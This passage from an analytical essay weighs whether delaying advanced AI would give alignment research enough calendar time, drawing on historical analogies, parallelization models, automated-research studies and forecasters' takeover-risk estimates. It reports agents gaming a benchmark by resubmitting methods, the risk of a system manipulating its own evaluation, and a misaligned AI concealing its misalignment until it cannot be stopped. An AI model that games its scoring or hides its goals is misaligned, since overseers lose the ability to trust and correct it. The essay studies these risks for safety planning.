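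In 1976, the year by which the campaigners had hoped for victory, Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues published evidence that a cancer-causing gene in a virus came from a normal gene in the cells of birds. The finding helped establish that cancer can start when a body's own genes go wrong. Researchers later used that understanding to develop targeted drugs, including imatinib, one of the best known, which reached American patients in 2001. They could not have designed such drugs in the early 1970s, however much money they had, because nobody knew what the drugs should act on.

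The extra money paid for laboratories and trained scientists, and some later discoveries probably came sooner because of it. Doctors also learned to cure some cancers, including most cases of childhood leukaemia, by trying combinations of drugs long before anyone understood the genes involved. This progress supports the view that partial measures add up, while the missed deadline supports the view that a field can lack an idea that funding doesn't produce on schedule.

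Cancer is also an awkward comparison because it is many diseases, each with its own obstacles. And it kills people one at a time, so doctors can test a treatment, see it fail and try another. If researchers get only one attempt at aligning a system capable of ending civilization, they can't rely on such trial and error for the last step.

### Theory

Soares's example of work that people can't divide is general relativity. Albert Einstein had the basic idea in 1907, when he realized that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight, and he published the final equations in November 1915. He spent a good part of those eight years on other problems.

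Help from others mattered at two points. In 1912 Einstein realized that he needed a kind of geometry he did not know, and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, introduced him to it. Finding the right collaborator probably saved him years. In 1913 the two published equations that turned out to be wrong, and Einstein took about two more years to give them up. In the summer of 1915 he lectured on the theory to the mathematician David Hilbert and his colleagues in Göttingen, and by November Hilbert had arrived at closely related equations. An outsider could contribute within months once somebody had explained the problem.

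So the delay seems to have come mostly from finding the right framework. A hundred more physicists in 1907 might have changed little, or one of them might have brought in the geometry earlier. We can't tell which from a single case. The case is also extreme. Soares chose it because it suits his argument, and Einstein worked with no deadline.

A larger collection of theoretical problems gives a rough idea of how long they can stay open. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal describes how AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The share that remained open fell by half about every 117 years. This steady halving means that an open conjecture has about a 0.6 percent chance of being solved each year, no matter how long it has been open. Its chance of being solved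 is about 3 percent over five years and 14 percent over 25 years.

If alignment depended on solving a single problem like these, a year's delay would add very little to the chance of success. It would add more if solving any one of several problems were enough. With ten independent candidates, the chance that mathematicians solve at least one in a given year is about 6 percent.

These figures probably make theory look slower than it is. Hard conjectures are more famous, partly because they resist proof, and mathematicians prove many smaller results in a few weeks that never get listed on Wikipedia. Bergal notes this bias and others, including that people may forget old unsolved conjectures, which would make theory look faster. A conjecture can also stay open for long periods when nobody is working on it. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem around 1637, and Andrew Wiles completed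 the proof more than 350 years later, in 1994, with help from Richard Taylor. Wiles had begun his serious attempt only eight years earlier, in 1986, after other mathematicians connected the theorem to a modern problem. Before 1986, a much larger team might have had nothing useful to do, at least by the route Wiles took.

The data also don't show how headcount changes the pace. There are far more mathematicians now than in the nineteenth century, but the curve pools old and new conjectures, so it can't show whether recent ones are settled faster. The figures also stop in 2020, before AI could do much mathematics, so a half-life estimated from human mathematicians may already be out of date. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to a geometric conjecture open since 1946.

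### Which cases alignment resembles

Much of today's alignment work resembles Edison's search or a vaccine trial. Researchers test a model for deception or for willingness to help with dangerous requests, and they can see whether it fails. A company can divide these tests among hundreds of people, but it still has to wait for some results, as Moderna did. Some failures may show up only after a model has worked on a task for weeks, and adding testers would not shorten that wait.

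Securing computers and building systems to monitor AI agents are more like the later stages of the bomb project. Engineers know roughly what they need, and they can build several versions and overlap the stages at some cost. More staff should save much time on this work if they arrive early enough to learn the job.

It is less clear that people can search for alignment methods in parallel. Scherer's calculation works if somebody can tell which of ten approaches has succeeded. If Soares is right that a method's success on present systems is a poor guide to whether it will work on far more capable ones, a hundred teams may produce many promising methods and have no way to choose among them. A reliable test would then help more than another fifty teams, and developing one might require several steps that have to be done in order.

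The search for a theory of how minds pursue goals most resembles the search for general relativity, or cancer research before 1976. If alignment needs such a theory, and if Soares is right that theories advance by generations, these cases give little hope that hiring more researchers could replace decades of work. They don't show that alignment needs such a theory. Edward Jenner managed without one when he protected people from smallpox in 1796, long before anyone knew what a virus was. But he could learn from mild infections before risking serious ones, and alignment researchers may or may not be able to learn from today's systems in the same way.

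People working in a field can also be wrong about whether they already have its central idea. The 1969 advertisement quoted Sidney Farber, a leading cancer researcher, who believed that a cure was very close and that the country mainly lacked the will and the money.

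## Whether AI researchers remove the need for calendar time

Hiring more scientists lets a company do more research in parallel, but each scientist still thinks at the same speed. AI researchers, meaning AI systems that do research themselves, could add parallel work too, because a company can run many copies of one system. Each copy may also think faster than a person, which would fit more steps that depend on earlier ones into a calendar year.

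### More copies and faster thinking

A million copies that think at human speed would still need four years to finish the chain in the ten-task project. Copies that think ten times as fast could do it in about five months, as long as every step consists only of thinking.

Most research also involves waiting, often for an experiment to finish. Suppose a project takes a year, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. Thinking ten times faster cuts the six months of thinking to about 18 days, but the waiting still takes six months, so the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, even instant thinking would at most double the project's speed, because nobody can speed up the waiting.

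The table applies the same calculation to one of the 25-year pieces of work in Soares's model.

| Share of the 25 years spent waiting | Duration if thinking is 10 times faster | Duration if thinking is 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| 10% | 4.8 years | 3 years |
| 25% | 8.1 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | 13.8 years | 12.8 years |

If theory is nearly all thinking, fast AI researchers may give the greatest speedup to the work that people find hardest to divide. Someone who needs five years alone to rework a field's basic concepts would need about five weeks at fifty times the speed. This is probably the best reply to Soares's argument, provided that AI can do this kind of thinking.

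It is a weaker reply to his claim that fields advance by generations. Restarting a copy with an empty memory erases its recent conclusions but not the habits it learned in training. A new generation might require training a new model, which takes time, and a model trained on much the same texts could have the same blind spots.

Some delays come from waiting for real-world events rather than for experiments. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord pointed out that however many copies of an AI are running, none can experience events that haven't happened yet. He compared a newly trained superintelligent system to a brilliant graduate who has never lived through a business cycle. The system might need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Ord was thinking of jobs like running a large company, but the point also applies to some alignment questions.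 To learn how an AI behaves after a year of working alongside people, researchers have to wait a year or build a simulation they can trust.

### How many copies can work at once

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, doubts that a company could make good use of an unlimited number of AI researchers. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by repeating what it already does, but a research team that repeats another team's work only produces a second copy of the same blueprint, which is almost worthless. Extra researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

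Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". His examples include Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents and a simulator of a factory's production line, which would let engineers test many changes at once instead of one at a time on the real line. He argues that the research effort a project can use is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or this technology. If a company has a million AI researchers but can usefully employ only ten thousand on a problem, the other 990,000 add nothing until its parallelization technology improves.

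He thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up with the number of researchers because that number grew slowly. If AI multiplies the number very quickly, the technology may not keep up.

A simplified version of his model shows what follows. Let R be the raw research input, P the most input that existing tools can use at once, and D the difficulty of further progress. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to

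min(R, P)/D.

Suppose R and P start equal and the first doubling of technology takes 12 months. Each doubling makes further progress twice as hard, but it also quadruples R, because better algorithms let the same chips run more and better AI researchers. How long later doublings take depends on how much each doubling raises P.

| Growth of P with each doubling of technology | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Trammell's case |
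|---|---|---|
| 4 times or more | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Parallelization keeps up with research inputs, and progress explodes as the usual models predict |
| 3 times | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | It grows faster than technology but slower than research inputs, and the explosion is slower |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | It grows only fast enough for steady exponential growth, and there is no explosion |

He describes two bottlenecks in AI research. One is the serial depth of experiments. Some of the computations in training a model have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments in parallel but don't shorten any of them. Shortening them takes better technology, such as faster chips. A company also can't skip the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter had only two possible values, a model with ten trillion parameters would have so many versions that storing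 them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

The other bottleneck is coordination. A million researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and divide the promising directions among themselves. AI researchers may be much better at this than people, since they can share code and records of experiments directly, and a new copy doesn't need years of education. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together, but still expects a limit.

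Copies of one model also think alike. Even if every copy of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, were as smart as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. If ten copies all choose the same approach, they lose the advantage Scherer found in running ten different approaches at once. Trammell thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because they can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain.

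He says that researchers have barely studied how quickly parallelization technology can improve, and he proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and see when extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way. Keeping the period fixed helps separate the effect of crowding from that of the problem getting harder. For the problem, he suggests making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. The paper behind his report suggests another test, using the history of a public contest to train NanoGPT faster. People could have found the past improvements all at once if each works independently of the others, but they probably had to find them in order if the improvements work only in combination.

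METR (2026) used the same contest to compare the cost of human and AI work. It estimated very roughly that each further 1 percent improvement costs $2,500 in human labour, and it proposed measuring the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. That measurement could not show whether crowding is the reason for the change. Much of alignment research also lacks an unambiguous score like the contest's training time.

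### The company with one week

A thought experiment by Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, supports a more optimistic view of what fast AI researchers could do. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
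| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | The median at a leading AI company | What a company gets by hiring fast | The world's 100 best |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research, and it does fifty years of thinking in one calendar year. SlowCorp is included to test our intuitions, since most people would expect it to achieve very little in its one week, however many chips it had. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of its year. He then asks why going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp shouldn't help about as much as going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

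The argument depends on the two jumps being similar. The post considers several reasons why they might not be, such as crowding. To allow for this, it gives AutomatedCorp fifty times as many workers as NormalCorp, but NormalCorp only five times as many as SlowCorp. The duplication parameter λ could therefore be 0.7 for the fivefold increase and only 0.3 for the fiftyfold one, and the extra workers would still contribute about a threefold gain in each.

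Losing labour might also slow research much more than gaining labour would speed it up. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water grows far less wheat, but one with a hundred times the usual water grows hardly any more. Labour might have a similar limit, and today's companies might already have nearly as much as their computing power can use. Greenblatt replies that aliens who thought fifty times more slowly than we do could use the same argument to conclude that thinking at our speed would hardly help them. Unless we have a particular reason to think returns run out at exactly human speed, he says, we should expect the jump from their speed to ours and a similar jump beyond ours to be about equally valuable.

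His estimate leaves little room for waiting. If the whole gain came from thinking fifty times faster, a twentyfold speed-up would require waiting to take up no more than about 3 percent of today's research time, and a tenfold speed-up no more than about 8 percent. These limits aren't strict, because AutomatedCorp also has more and better researchers, who might need fewer or shorter experiments. But the thought experiment changes speed, numbers and ability all at once, so we can't tell how much each contributes. It also assumes that the copies think differently enough from one another, which Trammell says they currently don't.

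In the discussion of the post, one critic argued that SlowCorp looks hopeless partly because AI companies have built their methods around much longer projects. A company that had always worked on one-week projects would have automated more of its experiments and learned to train models in a day. In this critic's view, judging SlowCorp by today's methods exaggerates the value of time, and therefore how much AutomatedCorp would gain from it. Another critic suspected that a thousand groups of AI researchers might have the same twenty insights fifty times, and thought a tenfold speed-up more likely.

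A third objection is that progress depends on experiments with models near the size of the largest ones, because ideas that help small models often fail in big ones. More labour doesn't make more of those experiments possible. AI researchers might respond by aiming for a smaller final model, so they could run many experiments close to its full size. One estimate in the discussion was that this could set them back by the equivalent of about four years of progress in algorithms, which a twentyfold speed-up would soon recover.

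The thought experiment is about making AI more capable, but alignment research may use labour differently. Theoretical work needs few chips, so it might speed up more than twentyfold. Studies of how AI behaves over long tasks would speed up much less.

### Alignment research with a clear score

The most favourable evidence so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The three researchers, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, tested that company's models. They chose ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), and had AI agents look for training methods that reduce them.

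For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. A copy would read what the others had found, propose a method and use it to train a small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the copy posted the result for the others. The copies never saw the test questions. To get a good score, a method had to improve the model on every benchmark, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

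For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result for each failure was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. However, an agent costs about $4 an hour and a person cost $150, so the same money buys many more attempts by agents.

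This kind of problem suits parallel search as well as Edison's search for a filament did. Five agents shared 150 attempts, so each made about 30 in at most two days. If each attempt needed a three-day test to reveal a failure, 30 attempts in a row would take three months. A company could run all 150 tests at once in three days, but then no attempt could build on an earlier one.

Building on earlier results seems to have helped. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading each other's findings on sycophancy, the agents closed 17 percent of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23 percent. Chen's team ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

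The agents did come up with similar ideas, as Trammell would expect. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic approach, and on power seeking 95 percent did. Their scores still rose, perhaps because the published literature already contained methods that worked. Copies that all start from the most popular idea in the literature could do much worse on a problem where that idea is wrong. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge found novel. In a separate behavioural test, the resulting method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

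Another experiment used one model to align a slightly more capable one, which is closer to what developers will need. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, while the released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The experiment therefore achieved a large part of the benefit in very little calendar time. But the audit covers only those ten failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive a lot more training on other tasks.

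### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied research where the agent has no numerical score to measure its progress. They found two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data differs from its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of AI use and a separate budget for chips. The papers' own authors then graded the results.

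The agents handled all the engineering. They debugged machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the authors gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Most of the problems were errors of judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. A separate AI reviewer in the setup never recommended accepting either paper and noticed many of the flaws the authors later pointed out. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims rather than starting again.

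Both agents also stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, so neither labour nor time seems to have held them back. Running more copies with the same habits, or running them faster, might just have produced more weak papers in less time.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. But they studied only two papers, and the graders, who had their own favoured approaches to the questions, knew that an AI had written the answers. The researchers plan to test newer models. A model that abandoned ideas when they weren't working could do much better with the same time and money.

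The search for a theory of alignment looks more like these two questions than like the ten benchmarks. In his July interview, Ord made a similar point about mathematics. He was impressed that AI had disproved a famous conjecture by connecting two areas that nobody had known were related. But he thought it unclear whether AI can identify which questions are worth asking, and he said it can't yet create new theories.

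Evidence from ordinary research work falls in between. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its researchers were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of their own. The company says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' work.

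An AI classifier decided which of those tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out any with an uncertain outcome. That probably favours tasks with a clear result, so the agents may need even more help with the rest. The figures also don't show how long each intervention took. If an agent does a day's work in twenty minutes and then waits two hours for a reply, making it think faster would save at most twenty minutes.

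### Checking the work

As AI takes over more of the research, the remaining human tasks matter more. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole process.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the limit. Let L be the amount of human labour, α (alpha) the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ (sigma) a number between zero and one that measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for too little on others. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity can't exceed

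L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

Suppose people must do 10 percent of the tasks. If extra work on one task can't replace any work on another, σ is zero and the limit is ten times the capacity of people working alone, because they can put all their effort into that tenth. If σ is 0.5, the limit is a hundred times that capacity. The human share therefore has to become very small before the gains are practically unlimited.

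Checking is the part of research that people are most likely to keep doing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review is already the bottleneck in Anthropic's programming, because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. A company can hire more reviewers, but some checks have to happen in order. If people need a week to check each of fifty steps before the next can safely rely on it, the work takes almost a year even if the AI's own part is instant.

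Developers could also let AI do the checking, which worked reasonably well for the ten benchmark failures. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. But Chen and colleagues warn that a system that pursued high scores more aggressively could manipulate the evaluation itself. Researchers who use AI to check whether AI is trustworthy need some reason to believe its answer. Errors are also most likely to go unnoticed on problems that people don't understand well enough to judge.

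People can lose some of that understanding when they delegate. Ord noted that a researcher who hands over a four-hour task misses what they would have learned by doing it, and that nothing speeds up the background thinking that happens during breaks and sleep.

### The ratio between alignment and capability research

AI researchers can also speed up capability research, which brings advanced AI closer. They help alignment catch up only if they speed up alignment research more.

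Suppose that, at today's pace of research, advanced AI is 24 months away and the alignment work it requires would take 36 months. The table shows how long advanced AI would have to be delayed for the alignment work to finish in time if AI suddenly sped up both capabilities and alignment research.

| Capability research | Alignment research | Advanced AI arrives after | Alignment finishes after | Delay needed |
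|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's speed | Today's speed | 24 months | 36 months | 12 months |
| 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 2.4 months | 3.6 months | 1.2 months |
| 10 times faster | 2 times faster | 2.4 months | 18 months | 15.6 months |
| 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 12 months | 3.6 months | None |

Capability research may speed up more than alignment research. Developers can often measure capabilities with a quick test, and AI agents already do well at work that can be tested this way. Chen and colleagues worry that harder alignment failures may appear only over days of work, which would slow feedback and therefore alignment progress. OpenAI writes that it can't assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace. Forethought, a research group, expects AI's work on its own software to cause a significant extra acceleration just as AI surpasses top human experts in many areas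 of science and engineering.

Trammell's limit applies to capability research too, so it could slow the arrival of advanced AI. Whether that helps depends on which kind of research reaches the limit first. Alignment theory could even progress faster than capability research if AI became good at it, because theory involves little waiting, while capability research has to wait for training runs.

Companies also decide how to divide their AI labour. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes between pauses in which a company moves computing power from capability research to safety research and pauses in which it uses that power to serve customers. Unless a rule requires the move to safety research, the computing power may go to other development. In August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. The computing power it used for experiments on models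 of that class fell by 59 percent in a week, but increased use on other models made up for about 85 percent of the drop.

If AI researchers make both capability and alignment research ten times faster, alignment research will still need calendar time, but each month will produce as much progress as ten months do today. In the example, a six-week pause in capability research would then be enough, as long as the AI researchers kept working on alignment. If alignment research became only twice as fast, six weeks would cover less than a tenth of the delay it needs.

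## What forecasters say a delay would do to the risk

The most detailed figures for how much a delay would lower the risk come from the AI Futures Project and people who work with it. Most of these figures concern the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts.

### A worked example and an estimate

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described an imaginary panel of outside assessors who judge that, at full speed, the takeoff period would last a year and a half and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. They think the chance would fall to around 40 percent if the government capped the risk that each company could run, and that the United States would still be ahead of China.

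The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and it offers these numbers only "for the sake of example". Gan's formal model of pacing starts from them, so readers could easily mistake them for a forecast.

The example also leaves out how long the takeoff period would last under the cap. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats the cap as equivalent to a twelve-month pause at the start, but that is Gan's own assumption. The AI Futures Project writes that a total risk of 40 percent across three leading companies means roughly 1 percent a month for each. At exactly 1 percent each, the total reaches 42 percent after 18 months and 60 percent after 30. For the total to be 40 percent after 30 months, each company would have to average a little under 0.6 percent a month. The group may have rounded up, but its example doesn't tie the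 35-point drop to a specific length of time.

Some of that drop would come from things other than time. A cap on risk gives companies a reason to choose safer but less efficient designs, pay for expensive monitoring and withdraw a model they catch misbehaving. The group prefers such a cap to a fixed limit on computing power for research partly because of these incentives. It also shares the view that extra time is worth more when it comes later, and thinks a fixed limit would add time mostly while AI is still fairly weak.

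The group refers readers to Lifland's comparison of plans for an estimate. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the figures from that comparison. Hamamoto wrote the article for a Japanese consultancy with help from AI and has already corrected several numbers from an earlier version, so the exact values are less certain than if they came directly from Lifland.

Lifland labels the plans with letters, as Greenblatt did in a set of plans for misalignment risk published in October 2025. In Plan D, developers race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1 percent of their resources on safety. In Plan C, the leading company gives up part of its lead to work on safety. Plan C+ adds time through domestic regulation. In Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI programme and uses the resulting lead to work on safety. Plan A is an international slowdown that each side can verify.

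Lifland puts the chance of a misaligned takeover at 75 percent under Plan D and 55 percent under Plan C+. He therefore estimates that domestic regulation would lower the risk by 20 points, much less than the 35 in the example. He says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

Everyone in the group would slow development aggressively once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. But only some of them think an aggressive slowdown today would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good.

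### What the added years in AI 2040 are for

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence forever but can slow it down enough for the world to be ready.

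In Hamamoto's account of the scenario, the two governments make their deal in 2029. Developers stop training new models while inspectors count the world's AI chips and learn to check what data centres are doing. Research resumes in 2030, and companies publish nearly all of it so that rivals and auditors can warn about dangerous methods. Developers improve AI until it reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, then stop because the methods for controlling such systems are reaching their limits. Researchers spend the following years turning alignment into a science and finding out how far they can trust the systems they have. In 2040, regulators begin to allow careful progress towards superintelligence.

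Only about half of the added time comes before advanced AI. In the group's full-speed scenario, AI that dominates top experts arrives in late 2030, and superintelligence follows within months. Under Plan A, AI that dominates top experts arrives in 2035, and superintelligence follows about five years later. During those five years, AI itself can do much of the research.

In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, explained why it wants so much time. He thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. But if people first built trustworthy AI researchers, he finds it plausible that a billion of them, thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could solve the problem in a few years. The plan therefore needs time to build the AI researchers safely and more time to use them.

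Rodriguez asked him why developers couldn't fix each failure in a month or two as it appeared. He replied that a capable misaligned system may realize it is misaligned and hide this until people can no longer stop it, so testing will miss some of the failures that matter most. He also expects several changes in how developers build AI before superintelligence, some of which may require them to stop, reassess and restart a training run with a different design. Safe systems may also take longer to train. These delays add up because they happen one after another.

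This is also an argument from serial depth, but the long chain consists of successive AI systems that developers have to build, examine and sometimes rebuild, rather than Soares's generations of theorists. Faster AI researchers could greatly shorten the examining and rebuilding, which may be why Kokotajlo hopes for a few years at the end, while Soares spoke of decades.

Under Plan A, the pause can continue if alignment remains unsolved in 2040. Kokotajlo still gives the plan about a 15 percent chance of ending in total catastrophe, and he expects that in reality people won't solve alignment in time.

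Much of the criticism concerns politics and economics. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside personal interest and greed. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubted that an economy could grow by 50 percent in one year, as it does in the scenario. A reader of the announcement thought that governments frightened enough to make the deal would take over the AI companies instead. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he was aiming for careful analysis and that more persuasive people could build on it. According to Hamamoto, the authors give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening.

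The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, thinks its greatest danger is going too slowly, because the deal might collapse first. He points out that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. A deal with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year would have about a 40 percent chance of collapsing within ten years.

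If the deal collapsed, people could be worse off than if they had never paused. Kokotajlo expects that the world's computing power would have grown tenfold or even a hundredfold by then, so a renewed race would go faster than the original one. The authors propose destroying the data centres built after the deal if it fails. Without a safeguard like this, an extra year lowers the risk only if the research done in it outweighs the added chance of a faster race.

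### A halt of unknown length

Some critics want to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers have solved the critical problems of alignment. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, like Soares, propose this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think solving these problems could take decades, but they don't set a minimum length for the halt or estimate how the risk would fall during it.

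Their pessimism starts with how developers make AI. A model contains up to trillions of numbers set by training, and nobody can read these well enough to explain why it made a particular choice or predict how it would act in situations unlike its training. Nobody can adjust the numbers by hand to give the model a chosen goal, either. Developers still fail at easier tasks, such as preventing models from cheating, lying to users or being tricked into breaking their rules. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a mistake.

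They doubt that a narrower pause would last long. If the United States stopped alone, they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped as well but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think some other country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if only the United States stopped, because much of China's progress depends on copying American models and methods.

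Someone who calls for a halt of decades may think that delay has to pass a threshold to help, but they may also think that every year helps and have a strict standard for acceptable risk. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Suppose the risk starts at 75 percent and halves every five years. The first five years would reduce it more than any later five, but it would take almost 15 years to reach 10 percent and about 31 to reach 1 percent.

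The proposed halt would also prevent anyone from training better models to study or to help with the research, though people could keep using existing ones. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. If the hardest problems appear only in more capable systems, researchers would have to solve them without being able to observe them. That would require theory, the kind of work Soares thinks takes decades.

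*AI 2040* is sympathetic to a halt and says it might be better than its own proposal, Plan A. It still favors Plan A, partly because frozen capabilities would give alignment researchers less to work with, and partly because it predicts that a halt would break down within a decade or so. The two groups have similar views on the speed of human research, since Kokotajlo doubts that people working alone could finish in a decade.

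### The estimates side by side

The table compares the estimates, using Hamamoto's figures for the lettered plans. Lifland's figures are medians that assume governments or companies attempt each plan from early 2029. His takeoff period ends when AI becomes capable of taking over, which may not be when AI first dominates top experts.

| Who and when | Time compared | Risk with less time | Risk with more time | What else changes |
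|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026, as an illustration | 18 months at full speed, against an unstated length | 75% | About 40% | Outside assessors, capped risk, safer designs |
| Lifland, 2026, Plan D against C | 1 year against 1.1 | 75% | 60% | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety |
| Lifland, 2026, Plan D against C+ | 1 year against 1.5 | 75% | 55% | The government regulates American companies |
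| Lifland, 2026, Plan D against B | 1 year against 2 to 3 | 75% | 50% | The United States sabotages China's programme |
| Lifland, 2026, Plan D against A | 1 year against 6 | 75% | 28% | International deal, published research, far more safety work |
| Greenblatt, 2026, Plan D against C | No lengths of his own | 45% | About 20% | As in Lifland's Plan C |
| Kokotajlo, 2026, Plan D against C | No lengths of his own | 90% | About 70% | As in Lifland's Plan C |
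| Scher and colleagues, 2026 | Potentially decades | No figure | No figure | Worldwide limits on training and research |
| Amodei, 2026 | An extra year or two | No figure | "Greatly" reduced | Coordination among companies, more alignment work |

Most of these people have worked together. Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2040* with three others, and the 75 percent in the group's example matches Lifland's figure for Plan D. The nine rows are therefore largely not independent estimates.

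The authors still disagree widely about the risk of a misaligned takeover under Plan C. Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at roughly 70 percent, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about half, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20 percent. Lifland's estimate is lower than the 60 percent in his own comparison, perhaps because the two figures are based on different definitions of the plan.

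Some of them have good records as forecasters. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, notes that Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in a 2025 contest on forecasting AI, and that Kokotajlo's early description of 2026 looks a lot like the real one. These records are a reason to take their views on the pace of AI seriously, but a weaker reason to trust their estimates of the chance of catastrophe under a treaty that nobody has signed, because no contest has been able to score such forecasts.

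### How much of the difference is time

Extra time can't explain the whole drop in Lifland's figures. Moving from Plan D to Plan C lengthens the takeoff period by about five weeks and lowers the risk by 15 points. Moving from C to C+ adds about five months and lowers it by only 5 points. If time caused both drops, each added month in the first move would lower the risk about twelve times as much as each added month in the second. Lifland's rounding of the lengths may explain part of this gap, but the main difference between D and C is probably that the leading company in Plan C takes the danger seriously and acts on it.

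Greenblatt's estimates also suggest that what a leading company does with extra time, and whether it would stop a project that looked unsafe, could easily matter more than how much time it has. He thinks the risk under Plan C is less than half the risk under Plan D. Yet a leading company that gives up its lead gains little time. In planning for such a case, he and Larsen assumed that rivals would overtake the leader within 1 to 12 months.

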